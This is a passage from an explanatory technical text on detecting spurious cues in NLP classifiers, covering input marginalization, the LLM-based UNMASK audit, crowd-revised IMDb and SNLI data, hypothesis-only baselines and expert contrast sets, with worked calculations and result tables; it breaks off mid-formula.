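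$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}} p(y \mid w, \mathbf{x}_{-i}) \; p(w \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $p(w \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})$ is BERT's estimate for the word $w$, and $p(y \mid w, \mathbf{x}_{-i})$ is the classifier's probability for the label when $w$ fills the gap. They call this input marginalization. With invented numbers for the horror review, it might look like this:

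| Word in the gap | Likelihood | Probability of "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.510 |
| comedy | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| horror | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| **Average** | | | **0.845** |

The probability was 0.95 with "horror" and averaged 0.845 over the likely alternatives, so the word contributes about 10 percentage points. Kim and colleagues make the same comparison with log odds, which spread out probabilities close to 0 and 1. In their film reviews, words that human raters had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 when the words were replaced with padding.

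Pham and colleagues repeated the study and doubt that averaging improves on plain deletion. Part of the original evidence came from replacing the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Averaging did best on that test, but plain deletion did best when Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead. Each method did better on the test that edits text the way it does. They also deleted the highest-scoring words from the training and test data and retrained the classifier, which should hurt accuracy most if the scores are right. Averaging showed no advantage on this test either.

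Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula. If BERT is almost certain that the original word belongs in the gap, that word gets nearly all of the weight, and the average hardly differs from the original prediction. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997. The word scored close to zero, even after they replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Excluding the original word from the average would not help much, because the remaining candidates would be implausible and the text would be broken again.

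Replacing a word with likely candidates can miss cues in stock phrases, which is a serious weakness because many spurious cues come from such phrases. In "swimming in a pool", "pool" is easy to guess, so it would get a low score even if the classifier relied on it completely. Replacing the whole phrase reduces the problem. Testers also have to check what the candidates mean. Likely replacements for "dull" include words such as "clever", which weaken or reverse the criticism, so a sound classifier should respond to them.

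### Training the model on masked text

Another remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing words as well. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

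They also compared five ways of removing words from models' inputs when the models had been trained normally. Using BERT's own mask token and stopping the model from attending to a word worked best. Deleting words was up to 4.7 points worse, and averaging over replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse, though these tests removed at least a fifth of the words at once. Training on masked text almost eliminated the differences among the first four methods, but averaging was too slow to include in that comparison.

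However, this training could strengthen spurious cues. If a masked copy of the horror review contains only the word "horror" and keeps the label "negative", the model gets another example linking the two. Feng and colleagues trained their model in nearly the opposite way, rewarding it for uncertain predictions on the remnants from input reduction. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at 85.7%, and the average remnant grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words. For example, "dancing" became "two man dancing", which does contradict a premise about a man and a woman. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this benefit.

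Rewarding uncertainty seems safer for testing cues because it doesn't train the model to predict a label from a fragment. Either way, the test result applies only to the retrained model, and a classifier already in use may rely on different cues.

### Rewriting the cue out with language models

A rewritten text can be natural, so the model needs no special training. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that language models produced natural edits but often failed to change a BERT classifier's answer. This counted as a failure because they wanted edits that change the answer. In a test for cues, the editor should remove a cue chosen in advance, whether or not the answer changes.

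Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process, including the choice of cues. Their procedure, UNMASK, works as follows for NLI:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MultiNLI pairs in batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that the task does not require. It writes each pattern as a rule, a line of code that is either true or false for any text. For the horror cue, the rule could be `"horror" in review.split()`.
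2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o corrects the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and rules that still fail leaves 172 of the original 625 suggestions.
3. A program applies the rules to the labeled pairs and keeps those that go with a label more often than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of tests. The association has to hold again in a separate 30% of the pairs. The ten best rules go forward, ranked by the strength of the association, how common the pattern is and how often it points to the right label.
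4. The program looks at pairs that contain the cue but have a different gold label. If the classifier gives the cue's label unusually often there, the cue passes.
5. GPT-4o rewrites a sample of pairs to remove the cue and keep the gold label. Its instructions forbid simply swapping in a synonym. The program runs the rule again to confirm that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
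6. The classifier labels the original and edited versions, and the program compares its probabilities.

The third step measures association with an odds ratio. Among the pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, 83% are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction are about 4.9 to 1. Among the other pairs, the odds are about 0.49 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the ratio of 10.01 that Ravuru and Srivastava report for this cue.

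The last step uses the paired shift, the probability of the cue's label after the edit minus the probability before it:

$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j^{\text{original}})$$

A negative shift means that removing the cue made its label less likely. Here is an invented example with five horror reviews, the first of which is the one above:

| Review | "Negative", original | "Negative", edited | Shift |
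|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **0.84** | **0.74** | **−0.10** |

The classifier still answers "negative" every time, so counting changed answers would reveal nothing. To judge whether a mean shift of −0.10 could be chance, a paired t-test divides it by its standard error, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $n$ the number of pairs:

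$$t = \frac{\overline{\Delta p}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-0.10}{0.079/\sqrt{5}} \approx -2.8$$

With five pairs, this gives a p-value of about 0.047. Ravuru and Srivastava confirm a cue only if the mean shift is below −0.03 and the p-value is below 0.01, so this cue would fail despite its large shift. With fifty pairs and the same mean and spread, t would be about −8.9 and the cue would pass easily.

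### Which NLI cues the models used

By this standard, nine of the ten cues were confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The same cues were confirmed in all three training runs of each model. The table shows BERT's mean shift, in percentage points, for five of the cues.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Shift | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
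| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

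Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. They are right in general, but RoBERTa's results for the cue in the row above are better evidence. BERT's shift for the last cue is almost as large as its shift for negation, which passed. The main difference is that the last cue was tested on 27 pairs instead of 421. They calculate that a test of this size would detect an effect like the one they observed only 34% of the time. They still think it more likely that BERT does not use the cue, but "not confirmed" describes the result more fairly than "not used".

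There is also reason for caution about the nine cues that passed, because GPT-4o removed cues together when a pair contained several of them. If horror reviews often mention gore and the editor removes both words, there is no way to tell from the shift which one mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each shift as an upper limit on what the cue contributes. Their NLI verdicts come only from joint removal. In a second task, detecting toxic online comments, they also removed cues one at a time. All ten cues had passed when removed together with others, but one, interjections, failed on BERT when removed alone.

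In one published edit, a fixed rule missed a negation that GPT-4o had left in the text. The premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis is that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o edited it to remove four cues at once, and the new hypothesis is that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as gone. A model that relies on negation in general could still use it, and the measured shift would then be too small.

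Edits that change the gold label can make the shift too large. In the audit, one reviewer found that 49 of 50 edits to online comments kept the label, but only 45 of 50 NLI edits did. The five NLI failures were subtle. For example, changing "never" to "rarely" can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a sound model should then give "contradiction" a lower probability. If one edit in ten lowered the probability by 50 points in this way, the mean shift would be −5 points even for a model that ignored the cue, which is past the threshold of −3. The borderline edits probably have a smaller effect, and the reviewer would have accepted all 50 NLI edits under a looser standard. Still, the audit makes the shifts of 7 or 8 points less convincing than the 15-point shift for shared words.

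The shared-words result has a different weakness. To reduce the overlap between two sentences, an editor has to reword much of at least one of them, which may make the entailment harder to recognize. A useful control would be an equally extensive rewording that keeps the overlap the same.

### Can the method detect over-reliance on sentiment words?

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their method to BERT classifiers trained on two film-review datasets, SST-2 (mostly single sentences) and IMDb (full reviews). The ten cues it found in each were words such as "worst", "stupid" and "superb". Only five on SST-2 and eight on IMDb occurred in enough texts to test, and none passed. The mean shifts were −0.3 and −0.7 points, from one training run per dataset.

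They expected this result. Sentiment words predict the label because they express what the task measures, so in their view a test for spurious cues should not flag them. But elsewhere they describe the same words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". These explanations are hard to reconcile, since a classifier that ignored sentiment words would struggle to judge reviews.

A simpler explanation is the design of the edit. The editor has to remove "dull" and keep the review negative, so the new text must express the criticism in other words. The example might become "This tedious horror has a script that put me to sleep". A classifier that uses the review's meaning will still label it negative, but so will one that only counts unpleasant words, because the review still contains "tedious". A long IMDb review usually contains many more such words. The test can detect dependence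 on one particular word that other expressions cannot replace, but it would probably miss a general over-reliance on sentiment words.

The fourth step of the procedure gives some evidence of such over-reliance. All eight IMDb cues passed it, which means BERT gave the cue's label unusually often to reviews that contained the cue but had the opposite gold label. This evidence is weak because a positive review that contains "worst" is often mixed and may be hard to judge for other reasons.

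A better test keeps the sentiment words and changes the gold label, as in "This horror is never tedious, and nobody could call the script dull". A classifier that counts unpleasant words should misclassify this sentence. Kim and colleagues found a natural example in SST-2, where a positive review says of the film *Solaris* that if it is a failure, "it is a glorious failure". Their recurrent network and their BERT model both predicted "negative", and "failure" scored high for that label in both.

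## Reviews and sentence pairs revised by crowd workers

Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to edit IMDb reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that their labels changed. They hoped that people who changed only what the new label required would leave spurious cues, such as a film's genre, unchanged.

### How the workers revised the texts

Each worker received a text, its label and a new label, with three instructions:

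1. Keep the text coherent.
2. Make sure that the new label describes it accurately.
3. Do not change anything unnecessarily.

Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. They accepted neither revision for 60 reviews and picked one revision at random for each of the other 2,440. They used 1,707 of these reviews for training, 245 for tuning the models and 488 for testing.

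For NLI, workers revised the hypothesis of each pair in one task and the premise in a second, leaving the other sentence unchanged. In each task, they wrote one revision for each of the two labels that the pair did not have, so every original pair led to four revised pairs. Three other workers then judged whether each new label was correct, and the researchers settled the cases in which the three disagreed. The researchers kept an original pair only if all four revisions passed, which left 2,266 of 2,500 originals and 9,064 revised pairs.

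The workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and a revision took them four or five minutes. The whole study cost $10,778, or a little under a dollar for each revised text in the final datasets. These are some of the edits:

| What the worker changed | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Review: a fact becomes a hope | The world of Atlantis "is fantastic" (positive) | It "is supposed to be fantastic" (negative) |
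| Review: the rating | "3 stars out of 10" (negative) | "8 stars out of 10" (positive) |
| Hypothesis: a detail removed | "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" (neutral) | "A woman washes dishes in the river" (entailment) |
| Premise: evidence added | "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" (neutral) | "An Indian man standing with only a camera on the bank of a river" (contradiction) |

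In the third row, the premise describes a woman washing dishes on a riverbank. In the last row, the hypothesis is "He is fishing", and the camera is a sign that he isn't.

### How far two editors agreed

Because two workers revised each review, Kaushik and colleagues could check whether they changed the same words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of positions in the original review where the two workers replaced or inserted something, the Jaccard similarity is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

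$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average similarity was 25.5%, which means that if two workers edit the same number of positions, about 41% of each worker's edited positions are shared. The average was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

This similarity is low but higher than chance. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) reports that the crowd's revisions differ from the original reviews in about 14% of the words. If two people each changed a random 14% of the positions, the positions they changed would have a similarity of only about 8%.

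The workers agreed to some extent on which words matter, but they could usually reverse a review's verdict in more than one way. A reviewer may complain about the acting, the plot and the length, and a worker doesn't have to remove every complaint to make the overall verdict positive. So a word that one worker left alone can still express an opinion, and another worker might have changed it.

### Sentiment classifiers on revised reviews

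Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier. The simplest were linear models, including a support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The others included a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the original test reviews and then, after the slash, on their revised versions.

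| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half original and half revised | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Training it on eleven times as much data raised its accuracy on the revised reviews by only ten points. BERT's accuracy was 5.2 points lower on the revised reviews than on the originals, a difference of about 25 of the 488 test reviews.

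The SVM trained only on revised reviews failed in the opposite direction, as one would expect if it had learned the cues in reverse. If most of the original horror reviews are negative, most of the revised ones are positive, and a classifier trained only on the revised reviews will associate "horror" with positive reviews.

Training on both halves cancels such a cue. Suppose that a word occurs in $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative originals and that no editor removes or adds it. The revised versions then contribute $n_-$ positive and $n_+$ negative reviews with the word, so its link to the label disappears:

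$$p(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{2(n_+ + n_-)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The SVM's weights fit this account. Trained on either half alone, it gave high weights to words such as "horror", "romantic", "script" and "especially", but after training on both halves these words no longer predicted sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues say that people never edit such words because they are irrelevant to the meaning. That is too strong for at least one word on their list, "even", which is among the ten words that workers removed most often from negative reviews.

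They also tested whether the combined training helps on other kinds of text, using Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. They compared it with training on the same number of original reviews, 3,400. Combined training did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. The exception was a model based on ELMo, an early pretrained network, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews. However, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) disputed that revised examples help for SNLI.

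### Are spurious cues to blame for the drop?

The SVM's 29-point drop has at least two possible causes. The model may rely on words that the editors left in place, such as "horror", or it may be unable to capture how the edits change the meaning. For example, "supposed to be fantastic" still contains "fantastic", and a model that adds up the weights of single words will probably count it as praise. A classifier could therefore fail on that sentence without relying on any spurious cues.

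Another experiment helps to separate the two. Kaushik and colleagues cut the edited passages out of the original training reviews, trained classifiers on the remaining text and tested them on intact original reviews. The remaining text also appeared in revised reviews with the opposite label, so in principle it should fit either label. Yet the SVM scored 57.8%, the Bi-LSTM 60.2% and a naive Bayes classifier, another word-counting model, 59.1%. Random guessing on 488 test reviews usually gives a score within about five points of 50%, so these three results are probably not luck. BERT scored 49.2%, which is consistent with guessing, although Kaushik and colleagues describe it as worse than random.

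The unedited words therefore predict the label, but only weakly. A classifier that used only these words would score about 58% on original reviews and about 42% on revised ones, a drop of 16 points, because the words stay the same while the label changes. This suggests that spurious cues do not explain all of the SVM's 29-point drop, though the comparison is rough because a classifier trained on full reviews may weigh the same words differently. Some of the 58% accuracy may also come from genuine cues, since the unedited words can include complaints that the editor did not need to remove.

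The revised reviews may also differ from ordinary ones in style. Some workers signaled sarcasm by putting words such as "realistic" in quotation marks, and others added a harsh remark in parentheses to an otherwise friendly sentence. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They ran this test because they worried that a classifier trained on both kinds might recognize which was which and treat them differently. But a difference in style could also help explain the drop in accuracy, because a classifier trained only on originals might do worse on any text with an unfamiliar style.

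The 77.3% figure probably overstates how much the revised reviews differ in style from the originals. If original horror reviews are mostly negative, a positive horror review is likely to be revised, and a model can use this without relying on style. A better control would be to pay the same workers to rewrite reviews just as heavily without changing the verdict. If accuracy fell on those reviews too, cues could not be the reason.

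BERT's drop on revised reviews is small enough that style alone might explain it, and later work did not reproduce it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a newer set of classifiers on the same 1,707 original reviews, and these scored 90.2% on the original test reviews and 91.7% on the revised ones. Film reviews therefore provide strong evidence of a problem in the simple models of 2019, but little evidence of one in pretrained models.

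### Revised premises and revised hypotheses

The results for NLI are much worse, even for BERT. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300, original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
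| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

After training on 500,000 SNLI pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on original pairs but 54.3% on pairs whose premises workers had revised. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 after training on a small set of original pairs, with scores of 71.9% on original pairs, 43.6% on revised premises and 59.8% on revised hypotheses.

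Revised premises test for cues in the hypothesis better than revised hypotheses do, because the hypothesis stays the same. Workers who revised the hypothesis seem to have often removed the old cue and added one for the new label. "No" is among the ten words they inserted most often when turning an entailed or neutral hypothesis into a contradiction. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. A model that relies on the cue can still label many of these pairs correctly, so they are a weak test of that reliance.

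BERT's 50.6% in the second row of the table probably has the same explanation as the reversed cues in film reviews. About 86% of the SNLI training hypotheses with "is sleeping" are contradictions. When workers revise the premises, each of these contradictions yields one entailment pair and one neutral pair, while each of the other pairs yields one contradiction and one pair with the remaining label. Contradictions make up only 7% of the revised pairs with "is sleeping", so a model trained on these pairs alone learns to treat the phrase as evidence against contradiction.

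### The hypothesis-only result, worked by hand

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM on the SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with revised premises, less than half the accuracy of guessing. The low score on revised pairs is what simple arithmetic would predict.

Take a hypothesis whose original label is contradiction. Workers wrote one new premise that makes it an entailment and another that makes it neutral. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence all three times and has to give the same answer:

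| Model's answer | Original (contradiction) | Revised to entailment | Revised to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Entailment | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Neutral | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If the model was right about the original pair, it is wrong about both revised pairs. If it was wrong about the original, it is right about exactly one of the two. With $a$ as the accuracy on original pairs, the accuracy on revised premises is therefore

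$$\frac{a \times 0 + (1 - a) \times 1}{2} = \frac{1 - a}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.690}{2} = 15.5\%$$

The reported figure is 15.4%. The formula also works fairly well for the other hypothesis-only models. One trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 60.2% on original pairs, so the formula predicts 19.9%, and the actual figure was 20.5%. One trained on originals and revisions together scored 44.0%, so the formula predicts 28.0%, and the actual figure was 25.8%. The formula should be exact for a single model and identical hypotheses, so the texts or the training runs must have differed slightly.

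The 15.4% therefore gives no information beyond the 69.0%. Any hypothesis-only model with the same score on the originals would have scored just as low on the revised premises, whichever cues it used. Such a model is right on exactly one of the three pairs formed by an original and its two revisions, so it scores 33.3% overall. The same design limited Niven and Kao's warrant-only model to 50%.

The arithmetic is more informative about the full BERT model, which sees the premise. If BERT had kept its original answer whenever the premise changed, it would have scored (100 − 90.4)/2 = 4.8% on revised premises. It scored 54.3%, so in at least 49.5% of the revised pairs it must have switched from its original answer to the correct new one, which it could not have done without using the premise.

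The other 45.7% of its answers were wrong, and the reason is harder to determine. A cue in the hypothesis may have led BERT to keep its original answer, but the new premise may also have been difficult or the new label wrong. Knowing which wrong labels BERT chose would help, since a cue should make it repeat its original answer rather than choose the third label, but Kaushik and colleagues report only the accuracy.

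Style is a less likely explanation for the sentence pairs than for the reviews. BERT was 64.8% accurate at telling pairs with revised premises from original ones, below the 66.7% it would have scored by always answering "revised". Any difference in style must have been too subtle for BERT to learn from this amount of data, so it is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop.

### Editing the premise when the hypothesis gives the answer away

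The success of hypothesis-only models led many researchers to suspect that ordinary NLI models ignore the premise too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that this does not follow. They compare a hypothesis-only model to a student given exercises with the relevant material removed, who has to look for giveaways but might solve the same exercises properly if the material were there.

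They tested this with RoBERTa-base, which scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They first compared the two versions' confidence in the correct label. Confidence was usually higher with both sentences, so the premise contributed something even when the hypothesis would have been enough.

For a more direct test, the researchers chose test pairs that were likely to contain cues because either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-count model had labeled them correctly. One researcher then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one pair, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the pair is a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, so the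 pair is an entailment.

They edited 50 pairs for each of the six possible changes of label. The other researcher then labeled the new pairs without seeing the old or the intended label. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A hypothesis-only model that had labeled a pair correctly before the edit must get it wrong afterwards, so a model that ignored the premise would score close to zero on this test. RoBERTa's accuracy was much higher:

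| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%. The word-count model scored only 16% when given both edited sentences, so the edits did not simply replace one giveaway word with another. That score is partly a result of how the pairs were selected, since many were included because this model had labeled the original correctly.

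Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results on a related task, defeasible NLI, in which the hypothesis is neutral and a model predicts whether an additional sentence makes it more or less likely. For example, the premise describes a man sitting in a dim restaurant, and the hypothesis is that he is eating. The additional sentence "He is browsing a menu" makes this less likely. A RoBERTa model given only the additional sentence scored 65%, so this dataset has cues too. They then edited 300 hypotheses to reverse the answer, leaving the additional sentence unchanged. The model given all three texts was right on about 75% of the edited examples.

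They conclude that models trained on data full of cues can still learn to use the premise. The evidence for this is strong, and BERT's results on revised premises also support it. They also write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but on neutral pairs that became entailments, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time and often still predicted "neutral". RoBERTa did best when a contradiction became an entailment, so the problem was not entailment itself. Since neutral SNLI hypotheses often mention a purpose or cause, RoBERTa may have learned to treat such details as a sign of "neutral" even when the premise confirms them.

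RoBERTa's 73% is well above the 54.3% that BERT scored on the crowd's revised premises, even though Srikanth and Rudinger chose pairs for their likely cues. RoBERTa is the stronger model, and they report the best of five training runs. They also wrote and checked the premises themselves, so some of BERT's errors may come from crowd revisions that were unclear or mislabeled.

Román Jaimes selected SNLI pairs by specific cues, such as "nobody is" in the hypothesis, and had a language model rewrite the premises. In 2025, ELECTRA-Small labeled both the original and the rewritten pair correctly in 63.5% of cases. A hypothesis-only model would score zero on this measure. ELECTRA-Small therefore used the premise in most of these pairs, although an error on either version counted as a failure.

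### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Editing premises by hand limits a study to a few hundred pairs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, instead replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, as with the premise "The dog barked" and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around", so the correct label is neutral. For pairs that a model had labeled "entailment" or "contradiction", they counted how often the label changed after the swap.

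The result depended mainly on the dataset. Models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset with weaker cues, changed their answer at least 97% of the time, compared with 47% to 82% for models trained on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa-base, the model that Srikanth and Rudinger had used, changed its answer 73.4% of the time, so in more than a quarter of cases it kept an answer that the new premise did not support.

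Some of these failures may not involve cues. A model that labels every unrelated pair a contradiction would keep its label for all the pairs it had already labeled that way, whatever words they contain. Separate figures for entailment would show whether cues are responsible, because an unrelated premise gives a model little basis for predicting entailment unless the hypothesis itself suggests it. A high score can also mislead. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that predicts entailment from shared words would pass easily, since random sentences share few of them.

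They also tested the large language model GPT-3 by prompting it with MultiNLI pairs. It changed its answer 92.9% of the time without labeled examples but only 62.0% with nine, even though its ordinary accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%. GPT-3 may have picked up cues from the examples, though nine pairs contain few. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the dataset during training and memorized the labels, in which case a familiar hypothesis could lead it to repeat the original answer.

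Random swaps do not work for SNLI, the dataset that Srikanth and Rudinger used. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped SNLI pairs by hand and found that "neutral" was correct for only 70% of them. Many SNLI premises mention a man or a woman, and annotators assume that both sentences describe the same person. A random premise about a man at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking over rough ground.

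## Contrast sets written by experts

The crowd workers who revised reviews and sentence pairs had general instructions but no list of abilities to test. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues argued that the people who create a dataset should write the edits, because they know best what it is supposed to test. Researchers who knew the data well, and in most cases had created it, edited test examples from ten existing datasets, including IMDb.

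### Pivots and their neighbors

Each contrast set is built around a pivot, which is an ordinary test example. Let $x$ be the pivot, $d$ a measure of the distance between two texts and $\varepsilon$ a small limit. Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around $x$ as all texts within that limit, together with their correct labels $y'$:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

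Here, "boundary" means the labeled texts on both sides of the dividing line between labels, although the word normally means the line itself. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample of these texts, usually chosen so that their labels differ from the pivot's. There is no agreed formula for the distance $d$ between two texts, so in practice an expert judges whether they are similar.

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model labels every member correctly, including the pivot. For $n$ pivots, with $\hat{y}(x')$ as the model's answer for the text $x'$, it is

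$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(x') = y' \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x_i) \cup \{(x_i, y_i)\}\,\big]$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so one mistake makes the whole set count as a failure.

### How the experts chose their edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend first listing the phenomena that the dataset should test. The editors then draw pivots from the test set and change them according to the list, usually so that the gold label changes. The edits should be small enough to leave any spurious cues in place.

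The editors should also work without seeing a model's predictions. Otherwise they may drift toward texts that one particular model finds difficult, and the set will be a poor test of other models. Gardner and colleagues do, however, let editors try a model on the first few edits to decide which phenomena to focus on. Ideally, a dataset would come with contrast sets before anyone has trained a model on it. Gardner and colleagues made all ten of their sets later, and they acknowledge that existing models may have influenced such sets.

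In one negative IMDb review, the reviewer had high hopes for the film despite a bad newspaper review, wrote "I was extremely tolerant, and sat through the entire film", and felt "quite sick" by the end. The expert made the review positive by replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy". The edited version still mentions the bad newspaper review, but a classifier that only counts pleasant and unpleasant words would probably classify it correctly.

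A harder example starts with a positive review of a collection of short films, which criticizes one of them: "It is really the weakest part of the movie". In the negative version, the expert changed this to "It is not the weakest part of the movie". Adding "not" to a criticism normally softens it, but here it implies that other parts are worse. The expert also made more obvious changes, such as replacing "greatest" with "most horrendous".

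The editors knew of several spurious patterns in DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. For example, paragraphs usually describe events in the order they happened, so a model can often identify which event came first by its position. The editors swapped the events in the question or the paragraph, or swapped their dates. They also replaced words such as "shortest" with their opposites and added reasoning steps to some questions.

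### Scores in 2020

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took one of the best models of the time and trained it on the original training data. The table shows six of the ten results, in percent.

| Dataset and task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
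| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: working out whom a pronoun refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Parsing: which word does a phrase belong to? | Biaffine parser | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, and an answer needs an F1 above 0.8 to count toward consistency. The other scores are accuracies. Scores fell on all ten datasets, but the drops are hard to compare because the tasks, models and edits differ.

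### What consistency adds to accuracy

The IMDb sets are the simplest case, since each has one original and one edited review with opposite labels. Suppose the original is negative and the edited version is positive:

| Answer for the original | Answer for the edited version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Both right |
| Negative | Negative | One error, same answer twice |
| Positive | Positive | One error, same answer twice |
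| Positive | Negative | Both wrong |

A model that makes exactly one error has therefore given both reviews the same answer, so the edit had either no effect on the model or too little to change its answer. A model that does this for every pair has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero.

Let $a$ be the accuracy on the originals, $b$ the accuracy on the edited reviews and $w$ the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. Adding the two error rates counts those pairs twice, so the consistency $c$ is

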